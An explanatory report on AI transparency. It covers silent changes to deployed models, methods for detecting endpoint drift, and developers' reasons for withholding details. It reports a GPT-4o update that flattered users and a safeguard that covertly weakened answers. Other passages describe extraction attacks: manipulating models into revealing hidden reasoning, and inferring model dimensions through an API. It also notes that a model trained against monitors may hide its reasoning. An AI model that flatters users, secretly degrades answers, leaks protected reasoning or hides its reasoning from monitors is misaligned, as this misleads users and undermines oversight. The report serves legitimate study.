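**Safeguards.** When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the model had a safeguard that weakened its answers to requests about developing advanced AI without telling users. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the system card disclosed this in only one paragraph of a 319-page document. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours, and the company apologised and said it would make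 the safeguard visible. This decision made the card's description of the safeguard as invisible out of date almost immediately.

The researchers had a good argument even though Anthropic had disclosed the policy, because someone who received a weakened answer could not tell from the card that it was among the 0.03%, and might have relied on it.

### Snapshots, change logs and retirement notices

Developers give programmers some protection against these changes. They offer dated snapshots, which are model names tied to one version, such as the GPT-5 of August 7, 2025. They publish change logs that list what they altered and when. They also issue deprecation notices before withdrawing a model, so that customers can test a replacement.

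A dated name normally promises that the weights will stay the same. The rest of the system can still change:

| Change | Does a dated name prevent it? | Where customers may learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint | Yes, if the provider keeps its promise | Release notes or a change log |
| Edited system prompt | Not in an app; programmers using an API can write their own | A published prompt or change log |
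| Routing to another model | No | A notice or an error message |
| Quantization | Not necessarily | The provider's technical documentation |
| Altered safeguard | No | A revised system card or a notice |
| Fault in serving | No | A status page or a later account |

The Transparency Index gives credit for some of this disclosure. Wan and colleagues gave a developer one point for publishing a protocol on versioning and deprecation, one for publishing a change log and one for stating the quantization of the model that customers receive through the developer's five main sales channels. The index gives no partial credit, so a developer that disclosed the precision on its own API but not at the cloud companies reselling the model would presumably get no point for quantization. A company can earn the versioning point by publishing a protocol, even if it doesn't always follow it.

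Retiring a model also changes what customers get, even with proper notice. OpenAI later withdrew GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2 from its Codex tool for people using ChatGPT subscriptions. In the forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*, one user complained that the replacement, GPT-5.5, used up the subscription's limits much faster, which a comparison of benchmark scores would not have shown.

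### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday, April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

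The fuller account, published on May 2, describes what OpenAI had checked beforehand:

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's own experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly covered harm by malicious users |
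| A release test for flattery | None existed |

OpenAI overruled its expert testers when it launched the model, which had not failed any tests. None of the testers had explicitly reported flattery, and some were more concerned about the model's changed tone. The company had to choose between their vague unease and good test results, and it later called its decision to launch "the wrong call".

The user trial was also poorly suited to finding this problem. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had probably made the model more agreeable. Its user trials also counted such ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would naturally do well in them.

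OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes said too little. It promised to announce even subtle changes in future, explain their known limitations and treat personality problems as possible reasons to delay a launch. OpenAI was unusually frank about the decision, but its account includes no measurements of flattery before or after the update. It called its explanation of the cause an "early assessment".

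### Three faults in serving Claude

A model can get worse without anyone altering its weights. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers and software degraded some of Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains them in detail:

| Fault | Main dates | Models affected | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | August 5 to September 4 | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first; 16% in the worst hour |
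| A server setting produced stray Thai or Chinese characters and errors in code | August 25 to September 2 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not given |
| A compiler bug sometimes discarded the likeliest next token | Late August to September 12 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Not given |

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) correctly reports that the faults went undetected for weeks and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at their peak. That peak was one hour on August 31, two days after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers. For most of those weeks, the share was closer to 0.8%.

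An error in a small share of requests can affect many people. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. If each message independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of at least one error. The messages were not independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

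The effects also depended on where customers bought access. Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults affected neither platform.

Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and so can still pass a benchmark. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had noticed problems. On September 12, Anthropic told customers on its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes, and it published the full account on September 17. It promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, which would have been the most direct way to catch the routing fault.

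### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic published a similarly detailed account on April 23, 2026, after users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. It reversed the change on April 7.
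- On March 26, it tried to save money and time by deleting old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. A bug instead deleted it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between uses of a tool to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later included one on which scores fell by 3%. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

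Goldman calls the changes to Claude Code quiet. That description is less fair to the change in reasoning effort, which Anthropic says it explained in a message inside the product. But most users kept the new default, and some evidently noticed the weaker answers without connecting them to the setting.

Anthropic also says in the account that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is true of the model's weights, but customers were complaining about the product. Anthropic had chosen the medium effort setting to reduce delays, even though its own tests had shown that this setting made Claude slightly less capable.

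Unlike the 2025 account, this one doesn't give the share of requests or users affected. It says the API was unaffected, so a researcher who tested the same models through the API in March would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code users were getting worse answers.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Outsiders began testing for such changes well before companies published accounts like these. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), by Chen, Zaharia and Zou of Stanford and Berkeley, compared that year's March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks. The coding test required answers to run exactly as the model returned them, and the June version often put formatting marks around its code, so even correct code failed. Critics pointed this out after many people took the results as proof that ChatGPT was getting worse. The added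 formatting could break a customer's program, but the test didn't show that the model had become worse at coding.

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so two different answers don't prove that anything has changed. A two-sample test accounts for this variation. The tester collects many answers from a trusted reference copy and many from the API, using the same prompts and settings, then checks whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. Earlier answers from the same API can also serve as the reference.

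Gao and colleagues used a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

P is the reference's distribution of answers and Q is the API's. x and x′ are two independent answers from P, and y and y′ are two from Q. The function k measures how similar two answers are, and E means the average over many draws. MMD is therefore large when answers resemble others from their own source more than they resemble answers from the other source. (Many statisticians write this quantity as MMD², since it is a squared distance.)

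Suppose the prompt is "Name a colour" and k is 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones. The reference returns "red" 60% of the time and "blue" 40%, while the API returns "red" 90% and "blue" 10%.

- Two reference answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.
- Two API answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.
- One answer from each matches with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

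So MMD = 0.52 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. If the two distributions were the same, it would be 0.

In practice the tester has only samples, which will usually differ a little by chance. A permutation test estimates how large a difference chance could produce. The tester mixes all the answers together, repeatedly divides them at random into two groups and calculates the MMD each time. With ten answers from each source in exactly these proportions, about 30% of random divisions would give a difference at least as large as the one observed, so the result would not show that the sources differ. With 100 answers from each, fewer than one in 100,000 divisions would give a difference that large.

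Longer answers need a different similarity measure k, because two paragraphs are almost never identical. Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. By this measure, "St. Martin's Press, 1988" and "St. Martin's Press, 1990" are nearly the same, whereas an exact comparison would treat them as completely different.

The researchers first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. In a typical case, the test detected quantization or watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as AI-written) about three times in four (median power 77.4%). It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit models.

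### Eleven of 31 Llama endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, each of which was one company's service for one Llama model. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers could run their own reference copies. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit model.

| Provider | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
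|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra and Together.ai | 12 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

In total, 11 of the 31 endpoints failed the test. Chance can't explain that many failures, because the threshold was strict enough that fewer than one false alarm would be expected. Liang, a co-author, also co-founded Together.ai, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that no provider learned of the results before publication. They also released their code and a dataset of a million answers, so others can check the method.

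The test compares answers, not weights, so it can't establish that a third of the endpoints "deviated from reference weights", as *One Token Is Enough* (2026) summarises the finding. A provider could run Meta's exact weights and still fail because of a badly implemented setting. Perplexity's answers, for instance, were less varied than the reference's. That could come from quantization or a different model, but also from a lower temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are.

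A difference also doesn't mean that the answers are worse. On coding tasks, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the MMD and the difference in accuracy. An endpoint that has changed can still pass, because a test with a few hundred answers can miss small changes. All of Together.ai's endpoints passed, even though the company had disclosed that it used quantization.

### Cheaper tests and harder questions

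Later researchers made the tests cheap enough to run continuously. Some APIs return log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each of several possible next tokens. In a 2025 paper, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and tracked these probabilities. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks of one endpoint would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. Chauvin and colleagues found 36 suspected changes at six of the ten providers, or slightly more than one per endpoint per year.

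Their method can detect a single step of further training, but it can also react to new hardware or software, and they did not try to distinguish these causes. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, returned log probabilities.

Chauvin and colleagues (2026) avoid this limitation by looking for prompts on which the two most likely first tokens have almost equal probabilities. At the lowest temperature, a model nearly always gives the same first token, but on these prompts a tiny change in the weights can make it give the other one. The method needs only the model's ordinary output, and they tried it on 131 endpoints.

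An alternative to Gao and colleagues' test, described in *DiFR* (2025), typically compares one answer from the API with 100 from a local copy of the model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models are harder to test because outsiders have no local copy. Outsiders can therefore only compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones. This can reveal a change after the first test, but not whether the product already differed by then from the model in the system card.

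Providers may also differ for legitimate reasons, such as ordinary variation in settings and hardware. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adjusts for this variation before testing for a substituted model. The test met its standard for false alarms on all 26 honest endpoints and, with a few hundred requests, could detect a provider that replaced 10% of answers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) reports that 250 requests were enough to tell 16 models apart when a reseller replaced one entirely with another. Quantization is harder to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model was detectable with some prompts but not others.

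Even a confirmed change may be harmless, so the next step is to measure how behaviour has shifted. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends first comparing an unchanged model with itself to find out how much of an apparent change is noise. Kaplan then trained two small open models on varying amounts of harmful medical advice. One of them can reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers hardly changed until harmful examples made up 90% of the training set, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the share of harmful examples grew.

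Kaplan altered these models deliberately, so the experiment is not evidence that any commercial product has drifted in this way. But it suggests that a company which lowers the default reasoning effort, as Anthropic did in March 2026, should repeat its safety tests at the new setting.

Finding the cause of a difference usually requires the provider's cooperation. In principle, a provider could prove cryptographically that it ran a particular model, but Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to generate the proof for a single prediction by a model far smaller than Llama.

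Nearly all of these tests also use APIs, while most people use apps. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants copy messages into ChatGPT by hand to compare the app with the API. GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API, even though OpenAI offers that API version specifically for evaluating how the model behaves in ChatGPT.

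## Why developers withhold architecture, data and testing details

Outsiders have to infer so much from a model's answers because its developer usually won't tell them more. Developers do give reasons for this, though often very briefly. For 27 of the 100 indicators in the 2025 Transparency Index, Anthropic's whole explanation was that the information is "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Amazon simply acknowledged that it does not disclose the information for 33. Google did the same for 30, but Wan and colleagues report that in some cases it also gave a reason specific to the fact:

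| What Google withheld | Its reason |
|---|---|
| Training data and how Google acquired it | Attackers could plant harmful material in the data ("data poisoning") |
| Computation and architecture | Disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help reverse engineering |
| Environmental effects | The industry has no standard method of reporting them |
| Total cost of development | The figure is highly confidential business information |
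| Some distribution channels and effects on society | They are hard to measure |

Google's answers are more useful than Anthropic's because readers can check each reason against the fact it supposedly justifies withholding. This matters because a good reason for withholding one fact may not apply to another.

### Competition

In its fullest answer, which concerns computation, Google said that disclosing the exact number of operations and the number of parameters "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" if it also had to describe the architecture and summarise the data. Figures that are harmless separately can be revealing together, because a rule of thumb for training computation links operations, parameters and training tokens, and anyone who knows two of the three can estimate the third.

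If Google disclosed a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, a rival would know how Google divides its computing budget between the two. Developers otherwise look for a good balance through trial runs, which also help them choose other settings. These runs took a fifth of IBM's budget for Granite 3 8B. If other developers spend in similar proportions, the disclosure would save a rival less than a fifth of its costs. That is still a lot of money for a company that spends billions, but the rival would also need the data, processors and staff.

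Energy use can also reveal how much computation went into training. An Nvidia H100 processor draws up to about 700 watts, so the 2.1 million processor-hours that OpenAI reported for gpt-oss-120b imply roughly 1.5 gigawatt-hours for the processors alone. If OpenAI had published only the electricity use, readers could have estimated the processor-hours from it. Google's stated reason for not disclosing environmental effects is the lack of a standard method. This reason is weaker, because Meta published two estimates for Llama 4 and named the method behind each. A company that wants to hide the size of a single training run could publish one total for all its training in a year.

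Competition does much less to explain why developers withhold details of safety testing. A rival can't build a better model from knowing how often Gemini refuses harmful requests. A parameter count becomes less useful to rivals as newer models replace the model it describes, which is a reason to publish it late rather than never.

OpenAI's behaviour fits the competitive explanation well. It published detailed numbers for gpt-oss, which it gave away, but withheld them for GPT-5, which it sold. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested in *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency* (2025) that competition might also explain differences between companies. It scored seven models for transparency on 21 measures and gave Meta's Llama 3.2 a score of 88.9 out of 100, Google's Gemini 1.5 62.5, OpenAI's o1-preview 44.7 and xAI's Grok-2 19.4. The group argued that start-ups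 that depend on selling access to a model may need secrecy, while Meta and Google have other income. It quoted Mark Zuckerberg as saying that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model".

Later results don't fit that theory well. Meta's score in the Transparency Index fell from 60 to 31 in 2025, though it still earned most of its money from advertising. ARI itself had said it couldn't be sure of the cause because it had compared only seven models.

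### What outsiders can work out anyway

Architecture details are also hard to keep secret, because outsiders can infer some of them from a model's outputs. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used ordinary API access to infer the widths of several of OpenAI's production models. A model's width is how many numbers it uses to represent each token between layers. They confirmed that two older models, ada and babbage, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and also determined the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, a much more widely used model.

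The width narrows down a model's size without settling it. In a network built like GPT-3, the number of parameters is roughly

12 × layers × width².

GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so the formula gives 174 billion parameters, close to the official 175 billion. But a model of the same width with half as many layers would have about half as many parameters. The formula also fails for mixture-of-experts models, which can have many times more parameters at the same width.

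Carlini and colleagues could also recover the weights of the layer that turns a model's internal numbers into scores for each possible next token. In GPT-3 that layer has less than 1% of the parameters, so a rival who obtained it would still lack almost all of the model.

This result shows that customers and rivals may learn a dimension that the developer chose not to publish, so withholding it protects less than the developer might think. But the result also makes Google's worry about reverse engineering more credible, since an outsider who has inferred one number could combine it with others that the company had published.

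### Limits on research papers at Google DeepMind

Competition affects scientific papers as well as model cards. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. According to the summary of that report in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), it had become harder to publish work that revealed commercially valuable techniques or exposed weaknesses in products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could still contribute to research elsewhere.

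Google had reason to regret its earlier openness, because its researchers published the Transformer design in 2017 and OpenAI built the GPT series on it. The same history also supports critics of withholding research, because the whole field, including Google, has since benefited from other people's work on Transformers. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports one such criticism, from the head of a European start-up. Small companies like Iris.ai have an interest in free research from large ones, but the warning may still be right.

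Delaying papers on new techniques protects a developer's investment. Restricting papers about a product's weaknesses needs a different justification, because they give rivals little to copy and the product's users need them most. If a six-month embargo is long enough to protect a strategically sensitive paper, it is hard to see why a parameter count would need protection for years.

The effect of DeepMind's tighter publication rules on its staffing is unclear. By August 2026 the lab had lost several prominent researchers, including its chief scientist, Jeff Dean. According to Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. Its share of such hires in Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% three years later. Zeki's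 founder said the decline coincided with the tighter rules, and Zeki's researchers thought the rules may have made the lab less attractive.

The departures are weak evidence for this. Of those who left in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, none of which is known for disclosing how it builds its best models. Staff who spoke to Nolan also mentioned rivals' cash offers, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and Google's position in the AI race. One former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab "were asked to build products for Google". Researchers who wanted to do open-ended science may have disliked that change more than the embargo.

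In September 2026, Google and DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute to make complex research accessible to the public and to bring outside researchers together with Google's own (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). Explaining research to more people is valuable, but it doesn't release any paper that Google has held back.

In November, DeepMind employees in London objected to contracts that forbid them to disparage the company. Dozens had joined an internal discussion of the clause, according to a Washington Post report cited in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). It is unclear whether Google would enforce the clause, or legally could. Such a clause restricts criticism even when it contains no trade secrets, so competition is a poor justification for it.

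### Copyright, privacy and other legal risks

Legal liability gives developers a much more specific reason to withhold details of their training data. In September 2025 a US judge gave preliminary approval to a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors who had sued it for copying their books. The judge had earlier ruled that training a model on books could be fair use, which needs no permission, but that this did not excuse Anthropic for building a library of pirated copies. The company's liability therefore depended on where it got the books, and most developers withhold that kind of information.

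Wan and colleagues name the ongoing copyright lawsuits as an incentive for developers to say little about their data. A court can order a company to hand over its records, but only after someone sues, and an author who doesn't know what is in a dataset may never do so.

Copyright risk is a reason to withhold the names of datasets, websites and books, and how the developer obtained them, but not the number of parameters, the cost of training or the prompts used in a test. It is little reason to withhold the total number of tokens or the mix of languages, because an author couldn't learn anything about a particular book from either. Yet eight of the 13 companies in the index earned no points for the properties of their data, a category that includes both.

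Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, even though a developer can't get in trouble for using a publisher's articles as agreed. The other developers' contracts may require confidentiality. Their lawyers might also worry that a list of paid sources would help other publishers argue in court that a market for such licences exists, which can weaken a claim of fair use. These explanations are plausible, but the companies have not offered them in the index.

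Some developers of open-weight models disclose their architecture but little about their data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta revealed their architecture when they released their weights, yet each earned only one of the index's five points for data properties. OpenAI similarly published gpt-oss's layer counts but not the names of its datasets. These companies therefore have some reason for secrecy that is specific to data. Copyright is the obvious candidate, but a well-chosen mixture of data is also valuable to rivals, and the index doesn't measure how much each motive matters.

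Privacy is a good reason not to publish a dataset. Text from the internet contains names, addresses and health details, and releasing the whole collection would spread them further. But privacy does not justify withholding the dataset's size or an explanation of what happens to a user's conversations after a deletion request, because neither would reveal anyone's data. At least five companies in the index left out the explanation about deletion requests.

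Legal risk can give the same developer reason to publish some documents and withhold others. All 13 companies publish their terms of use, and Wan and colleagues note that this helps a developer defend itself in court, because the terms set out how liability passes to customers and users. Only four published the results of risk tests at release, and a plaintiff could quote those results against them.

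### Copying a model through its answers

Developers also fear that rivals will copy their models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when a competitor does it without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of doing so on a large scale. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

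| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

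Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses, payment patterns and other records, in some cases with confirmation from other companies. Its evidence that copying took place is more detailed than its evidence of how much the copying helped. Anthropic also claims that these labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and uses this to argue for chip export controls, which it has long supported. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the exchanges, so the claim needs more support for DeepSeek than for MiniMax.

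People who train a model to copy another especially want the text in which the original works through a problem before it answers. Training on this reasoning helps the new model learn how to reach an answer as well as what to say. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too.

OpenAI decided to hide the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives three reasons: "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". Willison was unhappy with the decision. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, he took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other developers to train on reasoning it had paid to develop.

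OpenAI also cited monitoring as a reason to withhold a model's original reasoning. It wanted to be able to read the reasoning for signs that the model was, for example, manipulating its user. This works only if the company hasn't trained the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, since a model trained that way might stop writing down what the monitors are looking for. But reasoning without such training may contain material that OpenAI doesn't want customers to see, so it shows them a summary written by a model instead. OpenAI acknowledged that this has disadvantages.

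This is a good argument for not training the model's reasoning and a fair one for not displaying it in a consumer app. But it doesn't justify withholding the reasoning from safety researchers, who would use it for the same purpose as OpenAI.

OpenAI now puts more weight on copying as a reason to withhold details. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes an operation under way since early July. The operators obtained the models' "protected reasoning", OpenAI's term for the hidden record of how a model works through a task, by manipulating the models into reproducing it rather than by breaking into a database.

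A later OpenAI report contains direct evidence that hiding this record of reasoning helps prevent distillation. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained smaller models on coding and defensive security work. Models that learned from the exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries. OpenAI also reported that attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

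This protection makes it harder for customers to monitor their agents. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them, because the reasoning often shows the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. Someone who sees that sign in time can stop the agent before it deletes a file or sends a payment. Summaries can partly replace the full reasoning, but AISI found that up to 80% of Astra's were missing in long simulated hacking tasks.

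The need to prevent copying justifies hiding a model's exact reasoning and some details of how its developer detects copyists, but it doesn't justify withholding architecture or training data. Rivals copied Anthropic's models through 16 million exchanges even though Anthropic had published neither the models' size nor their architecture. Technical defences do seem to have helped. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data copyists collect by around 90 to 99%.

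### Misuse and leaked test questions

OpenAI cited safety as well as competition when it withheld GPT-4's size and training methods. Google made a similar point about computation, saying that specific numbers could help "bad actors triangulate even more specifics of our approach". The safety argument has two versions. The first is that the details help someone attack the existing model. This is weak for a parameter count, since people jailbreak chatbots with prompts and don't need to know the model's size. The second is that the details help someone else build an equally capable model without safeguards. This is more serious, but it applies only to facts that would really speed up the work, and only if the developer is ahead of the people it is worried about.

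Data poisoning is a real danger if a developer discloses exactly which pages it will collect and when, because attackers could plant text there to influence the model. But attackers already know that developers collect text from large public websites, and a table of proportions like the one OpenAI published for GPT-3 would add little to that. The danger doesn't apply to data that the developer has finished collecting and won't collect again.

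The risk of misuse most strongly supports withholding dangerous test questions and the methods that draw out a model's most harmful abilities. It gives developers no reason to withhold figures on water use or training costs.

Companies can also describe sensitive matters in general terms. Eight of the 13 companies in the index, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed how they protect their weights from theft. Anthropic and Google did so even though both had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues believe that a description at the level of detail they asked for poses little or no security risk, and the two companies evidently agreed.

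Developers also keep harmless test questions private, so that they don't end up in training data. This is a reason to withhold the questions and answers, but not the number of questions, the format, the instructions to the model, the number of attempts or the scores of human experts. Epoch AI keeps most FrontierMath problems private but publishes its prompt and token limit. A developer could do the same, and release the old questions once it replaces a test. It could also publish a cryptographic hash at the start, which is a short code computed from the questions. Anyone could later recompute the hash from the released questions to confirm that the developer had not changed them.

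A developer that hides its own test because the questions might leak should also want to find out whether its training data contains other people's tests, and to disclose the answer. None of the 13 companies reported adequately on this train-test overlap.

### The cost of writing documents

Some developers may disclose little simply because they are short of time. Companies release models every few weeks, and one told the index's researchers that its team was too busy to take part. ARI doubted that having more people to write documents explained Google's and Meta's good scores in its own comparison, because OpenAI had published more technical information about GPT-2, when it was a much smaller research lab.

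The later index gives a better test of whether staff numbers limit disclosure. Wan and colleagues class six companies as established technology firms and seven as start-ups. The established firms' final scores averaged 41 and the start-ups' averaged 40. Without IBM, the established firms averaged 30. Amazon and Google scored below Writer and AI21 Labs, which would not have happened if staff numbers were the main constraint.

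Some details also take much longer to disclose than others. Searching trillions of tokens of training data for test questions takes work, as does preparing code that lets outsiders repeat an evaluation. But a developer already knows its model's parameter count and can state it in one line, so saving time doesn't explain why a company that publishes 30,000-word system cards leaves it out.

The pace of releases better explains late documents and thin coverage of minor versions, but even there it is only a partial explanation. In October 2024 Anthropic released an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the old name. ARI notes that the company published the better benchmark results without saying what it had changed to get them. Confused programmers started calling the model "Claude 3.6". Anthropic had time to measure the improvement and write about it, so a lack of time doesn't fully explain the omission.

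### Why silence costs sellers so little

Customers could in principle force companies to disclose by assuming the worst about any that don't. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out this idea in separate 1981 papers. Suppose each seller knows the quality of its product, buyers don't, and a seller can prove its quality at no cost. Suppose also that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth.

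If every seller stays silent, buyers expect average quality, 50. Every seller above 50 then gains by proving its quality. Once those sellers have disclosed, buyers know that the silent ones are between 0 and 50 and expect 25 from them. Now every seller above 25 gains by disclosing, and the process repeats until only the worst seller has no reason to disclose. Buyers therefore treat silence as proof of bad quality.

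Robert Verrecchia, an accounting scholar, showed in 1983 that a cost of disclosure stops this process partway. The cost could be an audit fee or the profit lost when rivals learn a secret. Let it be 20 in the same example, and let x be the quality at which a seller doesn't care whether it discloses. If it discloses, it gets x − 20. If it stays silent, buyers place it somewhere between 0 and x and pay the average, x/2. So

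x − 20 = x/2, which gives x = 40.

| Quality | Seller's gain if it discloses | Seller's gain if it stays silent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 70 | 20 | Disclose |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | Disclose |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | Either |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | Stay silent |
| 10 | –10 | 20 | Stay silent |

All sellers with a quality below 40 stay silent, and some of them are much better than buyers assume. A seller with a quality of 38 gets only 20. The cut-off is always twice the cost of disclosure, so at a cost of 5 only sellers below 10 stay silent, and at a cost of 50 all sellers do.

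In Verrecchia's model, disclosure costs every seller the same amount. For an AI developer, the cost may rise with quality, because rivals gain more from learning how a better model works. Suppose disclosure costs each seller 60% of its product's value, the best product is worth 100, and buyers pay the average value of 50 if every seller stays silent. The best seller would keep only 40 by disclosing, so it stays silent. The others do too, because they would keep even less. This would fit Wan and colleagues' finding that developers said least about computation for the models that probably used the most of it.

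Several of the theory's other assumptions also fail for AI models:

- **Buyers can check what the seller discloses.** Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model. For a closed model, customers can't verify a list of training sources, so an honest developer gets little credit for publishing one.
- **Buyers learn about quality only from the seller.** A customer can try a chatbot for an afternoon. If it works well, the customer has little reason to think worse of it because its size is secret.
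- **Buyers agree on what a good answer is.** Everybody prefers a lower rate of invented facts. A larger number of parameters may mean a more capable model or just a more expensive one.
- **Buyers know that the seller has the information.** A developer that never searched for train-test overlap has nothing to report, and outsiders can't tell this from concealment. It may even prefer not to look.
- **Buyers care about the fact.** Carbon emissions and the use of an author's books mostly affect other people, so customers have less reason to punish silence about them.

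These failures help explain which facts companies publish. Nearly all companies publish capability results, which customers care about and companies can reveal with little downside, but few describe how they acquired their data.

Companies disclose more when more of the assumptions hold. IBM, which scored 95, sells to businesses, which share a model's risks and have staff to read the documents. Its advertising warns them that some other models were "trained on pirated data" and presents its own as trustworthy, in an attempt to make buyers treat rivals' silence as bad news. According to Stanford CRFM, companies that sell mainly to businesses earned on average about five times as many points for disclosing resources as other companies did. One of them, Writer, keeps its flagship model closed, so a company can disclose its costs and computation without releasing the weights.

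Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored 39, so having business customers doesn't fully explain IBM's score. Competition at the top of the market may matter more to Amazon than to IBM. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that took part in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues found no evidence that the five had coordinated, and suggest that large companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low rank but see little reward for a high one.

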